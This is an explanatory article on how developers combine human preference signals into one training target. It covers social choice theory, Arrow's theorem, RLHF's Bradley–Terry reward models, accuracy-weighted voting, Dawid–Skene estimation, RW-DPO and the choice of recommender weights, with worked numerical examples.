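# Combining several human preference signals: choosing, weighting and revising the aggregation function

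## Preference signals and the functions that combine them

Developers cannot specify in advance everything they want an AI system to do, so they train it on evidence of what people want. A preference signal is an observation that a developer treats as evidence of a person's wishes, such as someone picking the better of two answers, giving a film four stars, clicking on a headline, pushing a robot's arm out of the way, or typing "shorter, please". Signals conflict, and developers need a single target for training. An aggregation function is a rule that takes several preference signals and returns one score, ranking or probability distribution over the options. Most of the formal results about such rules come from the field now called social choice theory, where mathematicians, economists and political theorists have studied them since at least the eighteenth century, with ballots as the signals.

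A weight is a number that sets how much a signal or person affects the combined result. Counting everyone once is also a choice of weights, and so is leaving out people who weren't asked.

### Two problems with one name

In the classic case, many people each give one kind of signal. Companies that train language models hire people, called raters, to judge which of two answers is better, and use those judgments in training. The raters may or may not resemble the model's end users. Two raters may pick different answers because one of them misread the question or because they want different things, and the recorded choices look the same in both cases.

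"Aggregation" can also mean combining several signals from one person. A viewer gives a documentary five stars, abandons the next one after ten minutes, and tells the service she would like more documentaries. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a common form for such signals. They treat each one as a choice, often made without thinking of it as one, that depends on a single reward function, which scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. A signal is described by the set of options the person was choosing from and a grounding function, which translates each option into behaviour of the system. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown, and no translation is needed. For a correction to a robot, the options are all the changes the person could have made, and the grounding function adds the chosen change to what the robot was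 doing. Switching the robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six types of feedback, including ratings on a fixed scale, demonstrations, and descriptions that attach a value to a kind of situation and action.

This approach treats stars, corrections and clicks as evidence about the same unknown, so standard statistical methods can combine them. But it assumes that, for every signal, the developer has correctly guessed which options the person was choosing from. For example, a viewer who clicked on one of three films in a menu was choosing among those three, not from the whole catalogue.

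If one person has one settled preference and two of her signals contradict each other, at least one of the signals is inaccurate. Accuracy is how closely a signal matches the preference it is supposed to measure. A signal can be inaccurate because of noise, which is error that averages out over repeated measurement (such as a slip of the thumb), or bias, which is error that does not (such as a habit of clicking whatever is at the top of the page). Validity, a separate property, is whether a signal measures what a developer uses it to measure. A click that accurately records curiosity may still be a poor measure of satisfaction. Signals from different people can contradict each other even when every rater reports their wishes exactly, and cleaning the data will not remove such a contradiction.

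### A formal definition

Let $X$ be the set of options, let $i = 1,\dots,n$ number the people and $k = 1,\dots,m$ the kinds of signal, and write $s_{ik}$ for the signal of kind $k$ from person $i$ and $w_{ik} \ge 0$ for its weight. An aggregation function is a function $F$ that assigns to every possible table of signals $s$ and weights $w$ an output

$$F(s, w) \in \mathcal{O},$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all score assignments, all rankings, or all probability distributions on $X$. Many people with one kind of signal fill a single column of the table ($m = 1$). One person with many kinds fills a single row ($n = 1$). A working assistant with many users collects something like the whole table, with most of the cells empty. When the signals are themselves scores and there is one per person, the simplest choice of $F$ is the weighted average:

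$$F(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting method in much the same way, as a function from each possible list of ballots to a group decision. The rule must therefore cover ballots that nobody has cast yet. A voting method is anonymous if swapping people's ballots never changes the result. A rule that fixes different weights for different people in advance is not anonymous, and the extreme case puts all the weight on one person. A rule that computes its weights from the signals, say from how often each rater agrees with the rest, can still be anonymous in this formal sense while counting some people far more than others.

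Rules also differ in what they return. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* separates rules that produce a full ranking from rules that produce only a winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to want a distribution over answers instead. Language models already vary their answers, and on a controversial question, giving any single answer every time will leave out considerations that matter to one side.

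### Nine people and three answers

Suppose nine people judge three answers, A, B and C, and assume for now that a number represents how much each person values each answer.

| People | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | B, C, A |

If people vote on the answers two at a time, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, and B beats C by 9 to 0. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option in this way, as A does, a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda scored options by their place in each person's ranking. With three options, an option gets two points from each person who ranks it first, one from each who ranks it second and none from the rest. A gets 10 points (two from each of five people), B gets 13 (one from each of five people and two from each of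 four) and C gets 4 (one from each of four), so B wins under Borda's method.

Majority voting gives five people their favourite and four the answer they like least. The Borda count gives everybody a first or second choice, though the five value their second choice very little. Philosophers still disagree about which winner better represents the group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same rankings.

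### Strength of preference, and whether it compares

Majority voting and Borda's count use only the last column of the table. Their results would be the same if the five people valued B at 0.9 instead of 0.1, even though they would then like B nearly as much as their favourite instead of barely wanting it. Adding up the values in the table gives A a total of 5, B 4.5 and C 2. With the 0.9, B's total would rise to 8.5, putting it ahead of A.

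Adding also requires everyone's numbers to be on the same scale. Suppose the four people had marked their answers out of 1.2, and reported B at 1.2 and C at 0.6. B's total would become 5.3 and B would win, although nobody's preferences had changed. Stretching the four people's scale by anything more than an eighth is enough to make B win.

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed how to make the problem precise by asking which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the possible assumptions. $W_i(x)$ denotes the value of option $x$ to person $i$.

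- If replacing each $W_i$ by $a_i W_i + b_i$ loses nothing, with a separate $a_i > 0$ and $b_i$ for each person, then strengths mean something within one person and nothing between people.
- If the multiplier $a$ has to be the same for everyone, while the $b_i$ may still differ, then one person's gain is comparable with another's loss. This is what adding requires.
- If the same order-preserving transformation has to apply to everyone, then levels are comparable, so that it makes sense to call one person worse off than another. A rule that looks after the worst-off requires this, and it can do without comparable gains.

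People's preference scales may also share only a zero point, where options turn from welcome to unwelcome for each person.

In the nine-person example, everyone's values run from 0 to 1. This is a convenient way to put people on one scale, but it is contestable because it treats the step from least favourite to favourite as equal for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Daniel Hausman, doubts that such comparisons are morally attractive even where they are meaningful. A man content with cheap food and a man satisfied only by caviar may not be equally well off when each gets the food he wants.

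Relying on votes may not avoid the problem of comparing people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice does not need interpersonal comparisons of welfare in the narrow sense, but defends a broader version of the claim that it needs comparisons. Someone might hold this view because of methods like the Borda count, which uses no welfare numbers but treats one place in one person's ranking as worth exactly one place in anyone else's.

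### How reinforcement learning from human feedback aggregates

Nobody deliberately chose the aggregation function with the most influence on current language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to score well on a reward model, a function that developers fit to human judgments to score the system's outputs. RLHF has three steps.

First, developers collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some developers ask for scores or for rankings of several answers, though they often break the rankings into pairs afterwards.

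Then they fit the reward model $r$, in practice a neural network, which gives each answer a single number. To fit it they need an assumption about how numbers turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The left side is the chance that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The developer fits $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of $\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater picked and $y^-$ is the one she rejected.

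Last, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. If $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

In the nine-person example, five raters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A. Considered as a pair, A has a fitted lead over B of $\ln(5/4)$, about 0.22, and training multiplies the odds of A against B by $(5/4)^\beta$. When $\beta$ is 10, that factor is about nine, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often now gives A about nine times in ten, even though A has a majority of only one vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn more generally that when $\beta$ is large, small aggregation errors in the reward model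 become large errors in the finished system.

Their main complaint lies further back. Standard practice reads the Bradley–Terry formula as a picture of raters who share one preference and report it with noise. Five choices for A and four for B then mean that A is slightly better and that four raters slipped. Fit the same formula to people who want different things and it still returns one number per answer, so it still combines their wishes, only without anyone having decided how. (With unlimited data and a free score for every answer, it ranks answers by Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to another drawn at random. Once C joins the comparisons, the winner in the nine-person case is therefore B.)

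### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer rule would avoid all this. Condorcet had already found that majority voting can fail outright. If three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and the votes go round in a circle. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, stopped testing rules one at a time and asked what any acceptable rule would have to be like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents it, he wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

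1. It works for every combination of individual rankings.
2. It always returns a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. There is no dictator, that is, no person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

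Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five.

Borda's count breaks the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. All nine people in the example prefer B to C, yet moving C can change the winner. If the four people move C to the bottom, so that they rank B, A, C, then A has 14 points and B still has 13. The winner changes from B to A, although nobody has changed their preference between the two.

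The theorem still leaves many ways to combine preferences. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition. It also works when preferences have enough structure. Suppose people are deciding how long an answer should be, and each has a favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting among an odd number of people then always gives a ranking, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. A designer can also give up one of the conditions. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, for rankings in general, one must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies or vetoes. A reward model gives each answer one number, so its ranking can never cycle, and it must break some other condition. In the idealised case where it follows Borda score, it breaks independence.

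Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think the most promising way to avoid the impossibility is to give the rule more information than rankings. Sen found that the impossibility remains even when everyone reports numerical preference strengths, if the numbers are not comparable between people. Grades such as good, acceptable and poor don't measure how much better "good" is than "acceptable", but a rule that ranks answers by their median grade can meet suitably restated versions of all five conditions, provided the graders mean the same thing by each grade. When their thresholds may differ widely, a closely related impossibility applies, so the median rule also depends on a kind of comparability between people.

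Arrow's theorem rests on five conditions that Arrow himself called value judgments, so it is weak support for some political theorists' conclusion that the will of the people is an illusion. Even if they were right, it wouldn't follow that all rules are equally bad.

It is less clear whether the theorem applies to one person with many signals. The mathematics is the same when kinds of signal replace people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such uses, including the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's argument that the theorem limits how far scientists can combine different kinds of evidence. Susan Hurley argued against replacing people with moral criteria, because a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way, so a rule for weighing criteria need not handle every conceivable combination of rankings. Clicks and star ratings look more like voters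 than like moral criteria, since nobody knows how they will rank the options before collecting them. But a developer who knows that the clicks and stars come from the same person has some reason to expect them to be related, and any such knowledge shrinks the set of combinations the rule must handle.

### Six views on what to do

One view is that people and signals should count in proportion to their accuracy. Another is that the weight given to clicks, ratings and stated wishes should depend on what each of them measures. People who think the disagreement is real would rather hold a vote, which requires choosing a voting rule. Others would use a welfare function, which combines individuals' numerical gains and losses into one number, so that how much a person stands to lose can matter as well as which side she is on. Advocates of online revision would keep changing the weights or the rule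 while signals arrive and the system learns. The remaining proposal is to collect more information at the start: how strong a preference is, which options a person would accept, and on what conditions her wishes hold.

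## Weighting people's judgments by how accurate they are

Suppose a company asks its raters which of two answers correctly describes how two drugs interact. One answer is right whatever the raters say, and a pharmacist will spot it more often than someone who skims both answers and picks the more confident one. If the company weights their judgments equally, it ignores a difference in accuracy that it knows about. The person who skims has little reason to object to a smaller weight, since it makes the correct answer more likely to win, which she also wants.

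The statistical view is most persuasive when there is a right answer, people report it with error, and everyone wants the group to find it. Such cases include more than textbook facts. Some raters are better than others at telling which answer follows a company's written instructions, and a rater who predicts what an end user would choose can be right or wrong. Whether accurate people should count for more when people want different things is a separate question. When they want the same thing, a short calculation gives the best weights.

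### Weights for numerical reports

Two raters estimate the same quantity, say the average score that users will give an answer. Their reports are correct on average, their errors are unrelated, and the variances of those errors (the average squared error) are $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the company gives the first rater a weight of $w$ and the second $1-w$, the combined estimate has variance

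$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\sigma_1^2 = (1-w)\sigma_2^2$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

With more raters, each person's weight is still proportional to one divided by her variance, which is why statisticians call these inverse-variance weights.

If the variances are 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8. A plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the first rater alone.

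The formula only accounts for noise. If the first rater always scores answers two points too high and has a weight of 0.8, her bias raises the result by 1.6 points.

### Weights for choices between two answers

Now let rater $i$ pick the right one of two answers, A and B, with probability $p_i$, independently of the other raters. Before anyone reports, A and B are equally likely to be right. Afterwards, the odds that A is right are

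$$\prod_{i\ \text{chose A}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{i\ \text{chose B}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each rater who chose A adds $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ to the total, each rater who chose B subtracts it, and A is the better bet when the total is positive. The best rule is therefore a weighted majority vote with weights

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

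A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. One who is right 40 per cent of the time gets a weight of −0.41, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), for groups whose members share an objective but differ in ability. They also credit an unpublished 1981 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman.

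Suppose three independent raters are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker raters together cannot outvote the best one, so the weighted rule always follows her and is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time: all three raters are right in 32.4 per cent of cases, the best rater and exactly one other in 43.2 per cent, and only the two weaker raters in 3.6 per cent. Giving everyone an equal vote therefore more than doubles the error rate, from 10 to 20.8 per cent.

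Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, show that when the two answers are equally likely and equally important to get right, one person should decide alone exactly when her weight exceeds everyone else's combined. If her two colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time, she needs to be right only a little over 69 per cent of the time to decide alone. Below that level, simple majority does just as well as the weighted rule for these three raters. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general conditions under which the two rules coincide. Overruling the 90-per-cent rater would take six 60-per-cent raters who agree with each other.

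The 1984 theorem also covers cases where one answer is more likely from the start or one mistake is worse than the other. The company adds two terms to the total: the logarithm of the prior odds and the logarithm of the ratio of the stakes. If approving a dangerous answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, it adds $\ln 9$, or 2.20, to the side of rejection, the same as another vote to reject from a rater who is 90 per cent accurate. When these two terms outweigh all the raters together, the company doesn't need to ask them, because their votes can't change the decision.

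The proof assumes that every rater always answers, that each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is right, that the raters' errors are independent, and that the company knows the $p_i$.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A company can estimate accuracy by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. Where it has none, it can use the raters' agreement with one another. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure for doing this, with doctors who record different answers about the same patient in mind:

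1. Guess the right answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question, much as in the log-odds rule.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

Keeping a separate error rate for each true label, instead of a single $p_i$, lets the procedure represent a rater who never misses a dangerous answer but often flags safe ones.

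For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe answer 20 questions with two possible answers each. They all agree on ten. Ana is the odd one out on one question, Ben on three and Chloe on six. Measured against the majority answers, Ana is right 95 per cent of the time, Ben 85 per cent and Chloe 70 per cent, which gives them weights of 2.94, 1.73 and 0.85. Ana's weight is now larger than the other two combined. On the one question where they outvoted her, the procedure gives her answer a 59 per cent chance of being right. After another round, that figure is 69 per cent. (For simplicity, each rater here has one accuracy, and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand.)

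Changing the answer to that question may well be correct, since Ana's answers to the other 19 justify her weight. But the calculation uses no outside facts. The records are equally consistent with every estimated answer being wrong and all three raters usually being wrong. Only the assumption that most raters do better than chance rules this out.

For comparisons between answers with scores, Xi Chen and three colleagues published Crowd-BT in 2013. It adds a reliability $\eta_k$ for each rater $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

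$$P(k \text{ picks } y \text{ over } y') = \eta_k\, p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing $y$ under the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with $\eta_k = 1$ picks $y$ with probability $p$, one with $\eta_k = \tfrac12$ picks it half the time, and one with $\eta_k = 0$ picks it with probability $1 - p$. When $p$ is 88 per cent, a rater with $\eta_k = 0.9$ picks $y$ 80 per cent of the time. The company estimates the scores and the reliabilities together. A rater who often contradicts scores that fit everyone else gets a low $\eta_k$, so her choices affect the scores less.

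### A reliability for each kind of feedback

One person can also be more reliable in some kinds of feedback than in others. Showing a robot how to carry a cup is harder than saying which of two attempts was better. When Jeon and colleagues described comparisons, corrections and other signals as choices, they included a rationality coefficient, $b$, which sets how closely the choices follow the person's reward function:

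$$P(c) = \frac{e^{b\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{b\,r(c')}}.$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. At $b = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $b$ is large she almost always chooses the best option. Jeon and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that her choices are, on average, within a set distance of the best, and as little else as possible. The larger that distance, the lower her $b$.

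With two options, the log-odds of choosing the better one are the difference in reward weighted by the rationality coefficient $b$. Unlike $\eta_k$ in Crowd-BT, $b$ implies that mistakes are rare when one option is far better and common when the options are close.

Many developers left $b$ at 1 or used another fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and presses of a stop button. They first told the person which reward function to pursue, then measured how far her feedback departed from it. In simulated grid worlds, they fitted $b$ to five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces. The fitted value worked much better than the default when the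 feedback was poor, and almost as well as the true value.

Setting $b$ too high did more damage than setting it too low. If a person never makes mistakes, her true reward function remains among the best explanations of her choices whatever $b$ the developer assumes. But if $b$ is high, a single mistake can nearly rule that function out. Under her true reward function, a choice that gets her one unit less reward than the best option has a probability of at most 0.37 when $b$ is 1, and less than 0.01 when $b$ is 5.

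The coefficient also affects which feedback is worth requesting. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative when $b$ was high and comparisons when it was low, even when both kinds of feedback had the same $b$. Robot designers who always start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons may therefore be requesting the less informative feedback first.

Fitting $b$ also helped in simulations where people's errors were systematic and in a study with real users. Lowering $b$ limits how much a biased source can change the result, but it cannot identify the direction of the bias.

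### A weight for each comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weight each comparison separately, because an accurate rater can still click the wrong button and an unreliable one gets many comparisons right. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. Ordinary DPO treats every recorded comparison as correct.

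The new method, RW-DPO, uses the same formula as Crowd-BT, with a weight $w_i$ for comparison $i$ in place of a reliability for each rater. If $p_i$ is the probability that the true preference runs in the recorded direction, then

$$P(\text{recorded choice } i) = w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i).$$

With a weight of 1, the comparison counts as it would in ordinary DPO. With a weight of 0.5, the recorded choice has a 50 per cent probability whatever the scores are, so it has no effect on training. With a weight of 0, the comparison counts in full as a preference for the other answer.

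A single choice per comparison is too little data to estimate a separate weight for each one, so Luo and colleagues penalise any weight that differs from 1. They start with ordinary DPO, lower the weights of comparisons that strongly contradict the model's scores, train again, and repeat. Comparisons that agree with the scores, or contradict them only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1.

They also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose a developer knows the true scores of two answers and must judge from one recorded choice whether someone reversed it, when a reversal is as likely as not. If the scores differ by 1, she will be wrong at least 27 per cent of the time, because an honest rater often picks the lower-scoring of two close answers. If they differ by 4, the minimum error rate falls to 1.8 per cent.

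In simulations where Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, RW-DPO had an average relative error of 0.381 under random flips, against 0.632 for ordinary DPO. Simpler methods can achieve most of that gain. One published in 1988 by the statistician John Copas, which assumes a single flip rate for the whole dataset, had an error of 0.385. RW-DPO's larger advantage is that it loses little accuracy when no labels are flipped. Its error was then 0.178, against 0.162 for ordinary DPO and 0.311 for Copas's method. When the flips affected only easy comparisons, RW-DPO flagged 95 per cent of the flipped labels and 0.8 per cent of the correct ones. All the methods benefited from a validation set with correct labels, which Luo and colleagues used to choose each method's settings.

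They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, after flipping up to 30 per cent of the labels at random. For 2,000 prompts, an automated judge compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives the percentage of wins, counting each tie as half a win. It includes a version of DPO corrected with the true flip rate, and PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which mixes each comparison with its reversal.

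| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with known flip rate | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO did as well with 30 per cent of the labels flipped as with none, but probably not because it found the flipped labels. It lowered the weights of only about 30 per cent of the flipped comparisons, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped comparisons no more often than chance, yet it won just as often. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. With the settings Luo and colleagues used for the language model, no weight could fall below about 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a comparison.

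Two other results are reasons to be cautious about the table. With one pass of training through the data instead of two, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2 to 31.6 per cent as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent. After two passes at the highest flip rate, RW-DPO predicted 61.2 per cent of correctly labelled test comparisons, compared with 65.3 per cent for ordinary DPO.

### Weights from agreement

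Other methods use agreement as a direct measure of reliability. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) turns each judgment into a range of numbers. "Slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8, and a tie becomes a range centred on 0.5. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, the method estimates a consensus by starting from the median and repeatedly reducing the influence of raters far from it. It then ranks the raters by how close they are to the consensus and weights them by rank.

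The published formula and settings give four raters, ordered from closest to the consensus to furthest from it, weights of about 0.07, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.07. The furthest rater's low weight is expected, but the closest rater's is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement shows reliability.

Criteria can be weighted too. Pan and colleagues weight each criterion in proportion to how much raters agree on it, as measured by Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If kappa is 0.6 for truthfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, truthfulness gets a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25. This makes sense if raters disagree about harmlessness because they find it hard to judge. But if they disagree because they have different views of what is harmful, the method gives harmlessness less weight because it is controversial.

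Pan and colleagues compared their method with standard voting rules on a dataset that four language models had rated. They trained a separate model on each set of combined labels and tested each model on 200 pairs that the raters had largely agreed on.

| How the ratings were combined | Accuracy on agreed pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.5% |
| Borda | 78.5% |
| Condorcet | 79.5% |
| Copeland (net pairwise wins) | 81.5% |
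| FGD-Align | 85.5% |

FGD-Align's lead over Copeland's rule is eight pairs out of 200. On pairs where the raters disagreed, Pan and colleagues scored models higher the closer their predictions stayed to 50 per cent. The model trained on FGD-Align's labels scored 0.869 and those trained on the voting rules' labels scored about 0.83, but the original model had scored 0.876 before any of this training.

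The accuracy test scores a model by how closely it matches raters who already agree, so it cannot detect cases where those raters are all wrong. Nitzan and Paroush note that their theorem formally applies to a beauty contest if the "correct" contestant is the one most of the judges will support. An accurate judge is then one who votes with the majority. In drug safety, a rater who votes with the majority may be good at pharmacology or may share everyone else's mistake.

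### When raters make the same mistakes

The log-odds weights, Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT all assume that raters' errors are independent given the truth. Raters who read the same manual, use the same search engine or prefer longer answers violate this assumption.

For numerical reports, let $\rho$ be the correlation between two raters' errors. The variance of the combined estimate gains an extra term, $2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, and the best weight for the first rater becomes

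$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If two raters' errors have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 1 and 0, instead of the 0.8 and 0.2 that would be best if the errors were uncorrelated. Keeping the 0.8 and 0.2 weights gives a variance of 1.12, compared with 1 from using the first rater alone. If the correlation is higher, the second rater's best weight is negative, because her report mostly helps to estimate and subtract the error the two raters share.

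Shared mistakes can make a weighted vote less accurate than its best rater. Suppose one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and six others are each right 60 per cent of the time. If all seven are independent, weighting each vote by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy gives the right answer 90.1 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best rater alone. If the six copied their answers from the same website, their combined weight of 2.43 always outweighs the best rater's 2.20, and the result is right only 60 per cent of the time. The six are one source and should share a single weight of 0.41.

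Estimating accuracy from agreement makes this worse. Suppose Ben and Chloe always pick the longer of two answers, and the longer one is better on 70 questions out of 100. Ana judges the content and is right on 90 per cent of the questions, whichever answer is longer. Because Ben and Chloe always agree, the majority answer is always the longer one, and the Dawid–Skene procedure estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent. Ana picks the longer answer on 66 questions, 63 times correctly and 3 times by mistake, so the procedure estimates her accuracy at 66 per cent. Further rounds don't change these estimates. The most accurate rater therefore gets the lowest weight, and the estimates look very certain.

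RW-DPO has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues point out that if the flipped labels follow a pattern, the first round of training can learn it, and later rounds stay close to what the first learned. They simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference and measured the angle between the learned and true directions of preference. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the angle was 24 degrees for ordinary DPO and 22 for RW-DPO. With 40 per cent flipped, the angles were 58 and 59 degrees, and no other method they tried recovered the true direction. Their language-model experiment used only random flips, so it did not test this kind of error.

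If a company knows how its raters' errors are correlated, it can account for this in the weights, as in the formula above. Comparing the raters with one another will not reveal a mistake that they all share. A sample of questions with independently checked answers would show that Ben and Chloe are right 70 per cent of the time and Ana 90 per cent, and that Ben and Chloe's mistakes all occur where the shorter answer is better. The company could then count the pair as one rater.

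## Weighting clicks, ratings and stated wishes by what they measure

A company can check some of its raters' answers about drug interactions against known facts, but a video service has no known facts to check what a viewer would like to watch tonight. It has to infer this from what she clicks, how long she watches and what she says in surveys. On the measurement view, the weight of each signal should depend on what it measures as well as how precisely it measures it. With millions of viewers, the service can predict almost exactly how many people will click on a thumbnail but may still have little idea how many will be glad they clicked.

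### Faithfulness, noise and manipulation

Systems that rank posts or videos predict how likely a user is to do various things with an item, such as click on it or share it, and then rank the items by a weighted sum of these predictions. Employees usually choose the weights using experiments on users, surveys and their own judgment. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) worked out what the weights should be.

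In the model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and item 1 is worth more to her than item 2. An item's worth is how she would value it on reflection. The system's prediction for item $i$ and behaviour $j$ is

$$y_j(i) = v(i) + b_j(i) + \xi_j(i) + e_j(i).$$

Here $v(i)$ is the item's value, and $b_j(i)$ is the user's tendency to perform behaviour $j$ on the item regardless of its value, such as clicking on any title that ends in a cliffhanger. The random error $\xi_j(i)$ comes from training the predictor on limited data. The last term, $e_j(i)$, is the producer's effort to provoke the behaviour without improving the item.

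Each behaviour then has three properties that bear on its weight:

- Value-faithfulness, $F_j$, is how much more the user tends to do $j$ with the better item, before any manipulation: $F_j = [v(1) + b_j(1)] - [v(2) + b_j(2)]$.
- Noise, $\sigma_j^2$, is the variance of the random error. It tends to be high when the system has little past data on a behaviour.
- Strategy-robustness, $a_j$, is how expensive the behaviour is to manipulate. An effort of $e_j$ costs the producer $\tfrac12 a_j e_j^2$.

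The user is best served when the better item ranks first. If the producers make no effort, the probability of this is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j F_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A little more weight on behaviour $j$ raises the top of the fraction in proportion to $F_j$ and adds variance in proportion to $w_j\sigma_j^2$. At the best weights, the ratio between the two is the same for every behaviour, which gives

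$$w_j \propto \frac{F_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

If all behaviours are equally faithful, these are the inverse-variance weights again.

Suppose the system predicts both whether a user will click on an item and whether she would say in a survey that it was worth her time. The survey answer is twice as faithful as the click (2 against 1). But few people fill in surveys, so predictions of survey answers have a variance of 4, compared with 1 for clicks.

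| How the weights are chosen | Clicks | Survey | Better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 1 | 0 | 76.0% |
| Survey only | 0 | 1 | 76.0% |
| In proportion to faithfulness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 80.4% |
| Equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 82.9% |
| Faithfulness divided by variance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 84.1% |

The less faithful behaviour gets twice the weight, and weighting by faithfulness alone does worse than ignoring the differences. Survey answers should get more weight only if the company reduced their variance below 2, for instance by asking more people. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best achievable probability rises with the faithfulness of any behaviour and falls with its noise.

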